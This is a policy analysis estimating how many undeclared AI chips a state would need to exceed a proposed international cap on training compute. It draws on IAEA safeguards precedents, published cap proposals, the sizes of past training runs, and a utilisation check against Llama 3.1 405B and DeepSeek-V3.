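# How many undeclared AI chips it would take to match a capped frontier training run

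## Training caps, missing chips and the quantity to be estimated

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a large AI model. The model starts as a long list of random numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it a large body of data, mostly text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly. This process continues through trillions of tokens. Later stages of training turn the resulting predictor into an assistant, a programming tool or some other product.

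Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which makes it easy to count. One arithmetic operation is one FLOP, and a processor's speed is the number of operations it performs per second (FLOP/s). In the common designs of language model, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token: two to produce the prediction and four to work out the correction. The computation in a pretraining run is therefore roughly

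6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these only the active parameters enter the sum.)

That is far too much for one machine. Here, a chip means a data-centre processor built for AI work, also called an accelerator. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022 and has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. One H100 at peak speed would take about 1,150 years to complete the example run. It also could not hold the model, since 400 billion 16-bit parameters fill 800 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Ten thousand H100s, wired together to exchange corrections constantly, would finish in six weeks at peak speed, or twelve at half that speed. Real clusters stay well below the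 peak, so a run of this size needs thousands of chips for months.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. A chip-year is one chip running for one year, but the term means little without the type of chip, as in "H100-year". The example run takes 1,150 H100-years at peak speed, which could be 1,150 H100s for a year or 13,800 for a month.

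### From a cap to an inventory

A training cap is the most FLOP that an agreement allows for training one model. Governments could easily write a cap into a treaty, but checking compliance is harder, because inspectors can't tell from a finished model how long it was trained, or from the outside of a data centre what its machines are computing. They can count chips, however, and multiplying the number of chips a state has by their speed and running time gives the most computation the state can do.

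Most thinking about verification starts from that ceiling. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out a sequence in which inspectors first locate the chips, then exclude facilities that could not support a large run, and then check that the remaining ones are not carrying one out. Inspectors could start locating chips through declarations and physical inspections, or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then keep the count up to date with location-reporting functions on the chips or with cameras. In the last step, a data centre accounts for enough of its chips' work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

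Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow, covert data centres may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training allow many sites to work as one. Distributed training also weakens the exclusion step. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium holding that could be combined with others for a large run, and conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small sites.

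All of this depends on the inventory, and no inventory of this kind will be exact. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep declared nuclear material in peaceful use, has a formula for this problem. The agency takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there at the end. It calls the difference "material unaccounted for". As an invented example with chips, suppose a state starts the year with 1,000,000 H100s, takes delivery of 300,000 and scraps 50,000, so its books show 1,250,000. If inspectors find 1,240,000, then 10,000 chips are unaccounted for.

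Under the IAEA's rule for countable items, as opposed to powders and liquids, that difference should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. Chips are countable, so the rule applies in principle, but in practice the books would be partly guesswork at the start. Manufacturers sold millions of chips as ordinary commercial goods before any agreement existed, some through resellers. Owners scrap failed units without telling anyone, and smugglers have moved chips past export controls. The comparison with bulk material may be more realistic. The IAEA expects a non-zero difference for such material, with a relative uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. The 10,000 chips in the invented example are 0.8 per cent of the chips on the books. An error of that size would be unremarkable at a reprocessing plant, but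 that many chips could complete the example run in six weeks at peak speed.

### Declared chips and unaccounted chips

A state could break a training cap using chips that inspectors know about or chips that they do not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate verification tasks. One is to confirm that the use of known AI data centres is accounted for, and the other is to confirm that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Both tasks concern large-scale use, which the paper defines as thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

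Work on declared chips mostly concerns record-keeping and audits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing capacity and that outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a database of workloads measured in chip-hours. They consider their baseline version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even against companies that try to cheat. If a 6 per cent error applied to the working time of a million declared chips, it would equal the output of 60,000 chips running all year, so declared chips may well turn out to be a larger problem than undeclared ones.

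It is also a different one, and this estimate leaves it aside to focus on unaccounted chips, meaning chips that exist but that inspectors cannot match to a declared owner and site. A covert run is a training run above the cap on these chips. A ledger of declared workloads cannot reveal such a run, and Lifland argues more generally that a developer could evade almost any limit on the inputs to AI research by using capacity that nobody effectively monitors.

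The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason to take undeclared chips seriously. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states declare their nuclear material and how inspectors check those declarations. The early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon while under inspection, and governments then strengthened the rules considerably. Baker finds no known major failure in the stronger system, but it has faced few, if any, known attempts at serious violation, so its record is weaker evidence of reliability than it might seem.

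Many chips missing from the books will be broken, miscounted or sitting in a warehouse, so a shortfall does not prove a covert run. An agreement therefore needs a tolerance, meaning a number of unaccounted chips that its parties can accept without treating them as a possible violation.

### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA has used a threshold of this sort for decades. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure allows for material lost in conversion and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The current edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

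The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into the metal parts of a weapon, and uses these conversion times to decide how quickly inspectors must notice a loss. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA used them to set fixed timeliness goals, but allowed longer periods for states where it had already concluded that no undeclared material or activity existed. The current edition keeps the conversion times, and the inspection goal for each facility still has a "timeliness component". The table shows the 2022 quantities and conversion times beside the 2001 goals.

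| Material | Significant quantity (2022) | Conversion time (2022) | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds or mixtures | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds or mixtures | 1 month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
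| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Under the 2001 rules, a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more counted as a possible anomaly. A tolerance for chips would work in much the same way. The IAEA planned its sampling around a detection probability of 90 per cent where it wanted a high one and 20 per cent where a low one was enough. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less to limit the number of discrepancies its staff had to investigate.

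The precedent's method for setting a threshold carries over well to chips. An analyst starts from what a violator could make, allows for losses, and estimates the quantity that would make the violation possible, without waiting for evidence of intent. The IAEA's conversion times also assume a well-prepared violator, with the facilities in place, the processes tested and the non-nuclear components of the weapon ready. A cautious estimate for chips would likewise assume that the state already has the building, the electricity, the staff and the training data.

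The idea of a significant quantity carries over poorly to chips where time is concerned. Four kilograms of plutonium is half a significant quantity today and will still be half of one in ten years, but the same chips yield more computation the longer they run. At peak speed, 2,000 H100s would complete the example run in about seven months, and 500 would complete it in a little over two years. The state could then use the same chips for another run. A number of chips is therefore significant only in combination with a period of time. In a covert run, that period depends largely on the concealment period, which is how long the work can continue before it is likely to be detected. The IAEA can set a quantity of nuclear material first and then decide how fast its inspectors must work, but the number of chips that matters depends partly on how quickly a covert run would be detected.

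The threshold for chips would also go out of date faster than the IAEA's significant quantities, which were the same in 2022 as in 2001 because the physics of plutonium has not changed. A figure stated in chips becomes outdated whenever a faster chip reaches the market, which is one reason to state it in H100-equivalents. Better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same FLOP, so they may make a given cap less protective, but they do not change the number of chips needed to reach that cap.

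### No cap in force

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force caps the computation used to train an AI model. The closest great-power diplomacy has come is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes both as confidence-building measures that lack enforcement and verification and would not restrain either side's development of AI.

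When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of AI chips in China's account of the meeting. VOA also quoted President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which does not suggest that a cap is close.

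Wider groups of states have signed declarations with other purposes. The San Francisco Declaration, covered in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), is about supply chain security. A French-led declaration, joined by several governments and AI companies, covers information sharing and early warning of serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as voluntary and non-binding. US export controls restrict who may obtain advanced chips, and the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but neither caps the size of a training run.

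The cap in the calculation is therefore an assumption, for which several proposals supply candidate values. The quantity to be estimated is the number of unaccounted chips a state would need to complete a training run that matches or exceeds the cap before anyone is likely to detect it. The estimate needs five inputs: the cap, in FLOP; the chip's peak FLOP/s; utilisation, the share of that peak that goes into training, averaged over the run and including stoppages; distribution efficiency, the share of useful computation that remains when a run is split between sites; and the time available. The number of chips is the cap divided by the product of the other four.

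## Choosing the run to be matched

The cap is a political choice, whereas utilisation, chip speed and time depend on engineering and inspection. Published proposals for the cap range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The number of chips needed rises in proportion to the size of the run, so the choice of cap alone can change the answer by a factor of a thousand. A state that decides to cheat could also go well beyond the cap, so an analyst has to decide how large a covert run to plan for. The analyst also has to decide how much of the work around that run to include.

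### The proposed caps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors could monitor them. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training (any training after pretraining) and to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

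Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training computation instead. They set the cap below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods, and slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art at the time, which leaves some margin for better methods. Nobody knows where the danger begins, and they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

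The limit on post-training exists for a more practical reason. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. An agreement could not stop people from using these models, but it could forbid large modifications to them.

Arms control has precedents for setting a cap below what already exists. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Before their draft, *Taking control* (2023) had recommended the same number, a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT".

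The next figure up, 10²⁵ FLOP, is less clearly a proposed cap than the other figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which sets out ways to halt training above a threshold, mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, with closer scrutiny for runs that cross it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the same number as the earlier paper's strict limit, above which training would be prohibited. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the stricter reading is probably what he and his co-authors intended.

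Al Ramiah and colleagues give reasons for capping computation, but few for this level. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can't reveal failures nobody has thought to test for, whereas computation is easy to measure, already appears in legislation, and lets governments act before a dangerous model exists. They expect any fixed number to go out of date, so they propose a panel of experts that would lower the threshold when a new model reaches a given score on broad tests with less computation than its predecessors.

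*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap is meant to prevent a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves into superintelligence, a narrower purpose than that of the cap in the treaty draft. Aguirre accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems would remain possible below it, and would handle those through legal liability and safety regulation. He wants a hard and unambiguous limit because governments could verify it. The essay's *Appendixes* (2025) would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer very strong safety guarantees.

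Miotti and colleagues also chose 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* (2025), according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Aguirre endorses that plan but describes it as more centralised than his own, because a single international body would do all frontier development.

Both of the 10²⁷ FLOP proposals also limit speed. Aguirre limits inference (running a trained model) to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the peak output of about 101,000 H100s. Miotti and colleagues set their limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,100 H100s at peak. If their limit applied to the machines that do the training, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least three years. But a covert project would ignore it, so the estimate can use the FLOP caps alone.

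| Proposal | Training cap | Further strict limit | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP for post-training | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

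Existing laws use similar numbers as thresholds for regulation, not as caps. The European Union's AI Act imposes requirements on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). These requirements include safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, it requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million. Under either law, a company that meets these duties may train a model of any size.

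### How large past runs were

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden most of the well-known models of recent years, but a cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed all those with estimates below. DeepSeek and Meta reported the training compute for their models. The figures for OpenAI's and xAI's models are outside estimates, and the true values may be quite different.

| Model (developer) | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of a 10²⁴ cap | Multiple of a 10²⁵ cap | Multiple of a 10²⁷ cap |
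|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 66 | 6.6 | 0.07 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 400 | 40 | 0.4 |

Scher and colleagues give the figure for gpt-oss-120B, and *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the one for Grok 3. Rahman lists the other four. Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient reference point because its training compute is close to the example run's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

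Berg and Ho treated Grok 3 as the largest run known in July 2025, but GPT-4.5 may have been a similar size. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI computing, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the 40 per cent utilisation that Berg and Ho use in their projections, this gives a range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A round figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore reasonable for the largest run of that period.

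The size of the largest training run is harder to establish for 2026. Rahman's comparison stops at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Berg and Ho wrote before that. Earlier projections had training runs growing fourfold each year, and at that pace the largest run would have gone from 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months. Yet Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, and expected the company to exceed GPT-4.5 only with GPT-6. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, although only part of that money goes to training. Some run may well have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by now. Negotiators would need developers to declare their past runs to identify the largest one with confidence.

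### Three targets for a covert run

The smallest target is a run that just reaches the cap. Like the IAEA's significant quantity, it can be set without judging what a violator wants.

The weakness of this target is that a state would gain very little from a run slightly over the cap. The resulting model should be about as good as one trained with slightly less than the permitted computation. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, it might also be worse than models that people can already download. A tolerance based on this target could require inspectors to pursue very small shortfalls to prevent a violation that matters little.

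A state has more reason to exceed the cap by a large factor, and ten is a convenient choice. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold per year. At that rate, a covert run at ten times the cap would put a state about two years ahead of rivals who kept to the agreement and used equally good methods. The factor is still a judgement, and parties who would regard even a one-year lead as dangerous should use three.

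By the same arithmetic, a state that secretly improved its methods for two years could gain a similar lead without exceeding the cap. No inventory would reveal this, because no chips would be missing. This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI methods. If the parties instead lowered the cap as methods improved, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 10²³ in two years, and a smaller number of missing chips would then matter.

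The third possible target is the largest run anyone made before the agreement. It suits a state that lacked a leading model when the agreement began and wants to catch up. A state that already has such a model gains little from repeating the run. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this target is 500 times a 10²⁴ FLOP cap and 50 times a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. Under a 10²⁷ FLOP cap the run would be legal, so this target isn't useful for setting a tolerance.

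The record for the largest training run also grows for as long as negotiations take. Berg and Ho calculated that a US national project with Apollo-scale spending could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. They examined whether this was physically feasible and did not predict that it would happen. If it did, the record when an agreement was later signed would be about 500 times larger than Grok 3. Matching that record would take 20 times as much computation as a tenfold breach of even a 10²⁷ FLOP cap, so a tolerance based on the record would let much smaller violations through.

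A state could also commit a violation smaller than any of the three. Under the treaty draft, it could take an existing model and breach the post-training limit with 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the computation needed to reach the main cap. An inventory would have to be ten times more exact to rule this out. A tolerance derived from pretraining will not cover post-training, so the parties may prefer to treat it as a separate problem.

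### Work that the final run leaves out

A figure such as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP describes the training that produced a finished model. Before that run, developers train smaller models to test designs and settings, then scale up in steps to check whether the results hold. They abandon some failed attempts along the way. They may also use existing models to write training text, known as synthetic data. Post-training follows the main run and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the successful attempts.

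The proposals count this work in different ways. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including large searches for good settings. Aguirre's appendixes count all the computation that contributed to the finished model, including data preparation, fine-tuning, and the training of any larger model that supplied synthetic data. They exclude trials that people looked at and discarded.

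Under Aguirre's rule, a state could cross the cap with much less new work than the cap suggests. For example, if a new model learns from the output of an existing model that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the new model reaches 10²⁷ after only 10²⁶ FLOP of further training. Conversely, a state might need to run thousands of trials that it then discards, which would use a great deal of chip time but add nothing to the official total. Inspectors looking for missing chips need an estimate of all the work, regardless of what the treaty counts.

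The best-known evidence on that total is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Press reports on the company's finances put its 2024 spending on training computation at $3 billion. They also gave $1 billion for research computation, a cost that the accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research computation in 2024 and brings the total for research and development to about $5 billion. Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the total.

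That tenth is uncertain, mostly because of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges for chip count, run length and hourly price put the cost of that model alone between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The underlying financial documents also date from September 2024 and relied on projections for the end of the year.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since provided a check by disclosing their spending on research computation when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these disclosures with the estimated cost of the models each company released. It offsets the spending and release periods by a quarter of a year, because companies pay for the computation some months before a release.

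| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computation | Share spent on final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, its video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put the model at about 40 per cent of the company's training computation, but their estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, close to those of the other two companies. That figure is probably too low, because they could not also remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total.

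These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that they may not match shares of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Spending shares are useful for estimating missing chips because a covert project must hold its chips whether or not they are busy, and rental spending is a fair measure of how long a company holds them. The ratios in the last column can therefore serve directly as multipliers for the final run, provided that the later conversion into chips uses the final run's utilisation throughout.

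### Would a covert project need as many experiments?

OpenAI's $5 billion research budget covered video generation, smaller models, basic research and models it never released. A state planning one covert run could drop most of this work and learn from other developers as well. Denain and Wu describe how followers can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, train on text from leading models, or study how those models behave. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. Followers would therefore probably use a larger share of their computation for final runs.

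The evidence for this is thin. MiniMax fits the pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which would be one way to save on experiments. Z.ai is also behind the leaders, yet its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question, given the wide margins of error. Both Chinese companies were also trying to sell competitive products, so they had reason to keep experimenting after they had a recipe that worked. A state that only wanted to repeat a known result would have less reason to, so the commercial ratios probably overstate what it needs.

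How much they overstate it depends on the target. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B openly and reported its training computation, and Rahman describes it as the largest published open-source model by that measure. A state aiming for 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP could follow a public recipe already shown to work at that scale. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be working at more than ten times the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Berg and Ho point out that scaling up usually requires test runs to reduce the risk of failure, and suggest that this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff effort than expected.

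The size of a final training run is a poor guide to the total computation used to develop a model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### A low and a high multiplier

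The low case assumes that a state repeats a published training recipe and does not abandon any full-size training runs. It also assumes that the state already has its training data, consistent with the cautious assumption that a violator would be well prepared. Ordinary stoppages need no extra allowance because utilisation already includes them.

Post-training is then the main addition. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's early reasoning models needed between 1 and 30 per cent as much computation as their base models. DeepSeek's models provide a rough check. Scher and colleagues estimate that its reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including 3.3 × 10²⁴ for its base model, DeepSeek-V3, so post-training added about 20 per cent to the original run. Adding another 10 per cent for small test runs, which is a modest guess, gives a multiplier of 1.3.

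The high case assumes a state that must develop its own training methods at a scale for which no public recipe exists. OpenAI's ratio of 10.4 suggests a multiplier of about 10. Denain and Wu include post-training in their final runs, so a multiplier for pretraining alone would be somewhat higher, perhaps 12 or 13. But OpenAI's spending on unrelated products inflates the ratio, probably by more than including post-training lowers it, so 10 is a reasonable round number. MiniMax's ratio of 4.4 falls between the two cases and may be more accurate for a competent follower.

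| Target | Final run (FLOP) | With multiplier of 1.3 | With multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a 10²⁴ cap | 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Reach a 10²⁵ cap, or exceed a 10²⁴ cap tenfold | 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Exceed a 10²⁵ cap tenfold | 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Match the largest run of mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Reach a 10²⁷ cap | 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
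| Exceed a 10²⁷ cap tenfold | 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ |

The low multiplier is more plausible in the first two rows, where a state could copy what others have done, and the high one is more plausible from the fourth row down. Some of the additional work could be done on declared chips, since an agreement would presumably still permit small training runs and the use of existing models. This is a reason to give the low multiplier more weight when setting a tolerance, even for the larger targets. An analyst who assumes that a covert project needs ten times the computation of its final run will also conclude that it needs ten times the chips, and may accept a shortfall large enough for a state with a good training recipe to match the run.

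## Converting a cap into chip-years

The five inputs combine in a single division:

chips = cap ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × distribution efficiency × seconds)

The part in brackets is the useful work one chip does in the time available. Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for a chip whose arithmetic units are never idle, and multiplying it by utilisation and distribution efficiency gives the chip's actual throughput. Distribution efficiency equals 1 for a single cluster, which all the figures here assume. The last term is the length of the run, which is at most the concealment period. An analyst who plans for a tenfold breach, or who wants to include experiments and post-training, replaces the cap with that larger total.

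### A worked case

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and a state wants to match it in 90 days with H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip delivers 40 per cent of 990 trillion FLOP/s, or 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so one chip completes about 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. Dividing 10²⁵ by that number shows that the state needs about 3,250 chips.

If the state had only 45 days, it would need 6,500 chips, and with 180 days it would need about 1,620. The product of chips and time is about 800 H100-years in all three cases. Chip-years are therefore a convenient intermediate unit, because an analyst can calculate them before anyone has agreed how long a covert run could last, then divide by that time to get the number of chips.

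A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year. Training runs capped at 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP therefore need about 80, 800, 8,000 and 80,000 H100-years. These figures cover only the final run. Including surrounding work raises the 800 H100-years for a 10²⁵ FLOP run to 1,040 with the low multiplier of 1.3, or 8,000 with the high multiplier of 10.

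In practice, doubling the number of chips cuts training time by slightly less than half. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 H100s in one configuration and 16,384 in another. Each chip delivered about 430 trillion FLOP/s in the smaller configuration and 400 trillion in the larger one, so doubling the chips raised the chip-years needed by about 7.5 per cent. Meta kept the number of tokens in each batch constant, which left each group of chips with less work between exchanges of data. This loss hardly matters for setting a tolerance, but it means a hurried run needs somewhat more chips than the formula gives at a fixed utilisation.

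### Two documented runs

Meta and DeepSeek have published enough about two large runs to check the formula. The check divides each run's FLOP by the chip-seconds it took and compares the result with the chip's peak.

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. That is 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, so the chips averaged 342 trillion FLOP/s each, or about 35 per cent of their peak.

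The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800 has slower links between chips but the same peak speed for 16-bit training. Each chip averaged 343 trillion FLOP/s, again about 35 per cent of peak.

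| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H100 | H800 |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Chip-years | 3,520 | 304 |
| Average FLOP/s per chip | 342 trillion | 343 trillion |
| Utilisation from chip-hours | 35% | 35% |
| Utilisation the developer reports | 38–43% | 39% or 44% |
| Chip-years by the formula at 40% | 3,040 | 263 |

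Both runs needed about 16 per cent more chip-years than the formula predicts at 40 per cent utilisation. The averages are nearly identical partly by coincidence, because the two companies worked in different ways and counted their hours differently.

Meta's reported rates of 38 to 43 per cent apply while the training job is running. Over a 54-day period, Meta spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training. If that share was close to 90 per cent for the whole run, a rate of 41 per cent while running averages about 37 per cent overall.

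The rest of the gap may come from how people count operations. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. The rule gives 2.43 trillion FLOP per token for Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for the same model gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 trillion per token, which is 9 per cent more. On Nvidia's count, Meta's average over the whole run would be nearly 38 per cent, about what a 41 per cent rate and a little over 90 per cent effective time would give. The chip-hours may also include some work outside pretraining, since the model card describes them as the total for training the model.

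DeepSeek's gap comes entirely from how operations are counted. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's follow-up paper on hardware, counts 250 billion FLOP per token, where the simple rule gives 222 billion. At 250 billion, the chip-hours imply 386 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and the paper reports 385 trillion, or 39 per cent. The paper also gives 432 trillion, or 44 per cent, for the same training at the same speed. This higher figure counts a full table of comparisons between tokens, although nearly half of them are unnecessary because a token in this kind of model is only compared with tokens that came before it.

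DeepSeek's total of 2,664,000 chip-hours seems to leave out stoppages. The technical report gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly this total, so the company appears to have multiplied a steady speed by the number of tokens. DeepSeek describes the run as very stable, with no need to repeat any of it, and says that pretraining took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Without stoppages it would have taken 54 days. If it took 60, average utilisation was about 31 per cent.

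*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures altogether. The agreement between the two DeepSeek papers doesn't settle this, because both use the same measured speed. But 39 per cent is an ordinary result for a well-run cluster, and the check found nothing implausible in the pretraining total.

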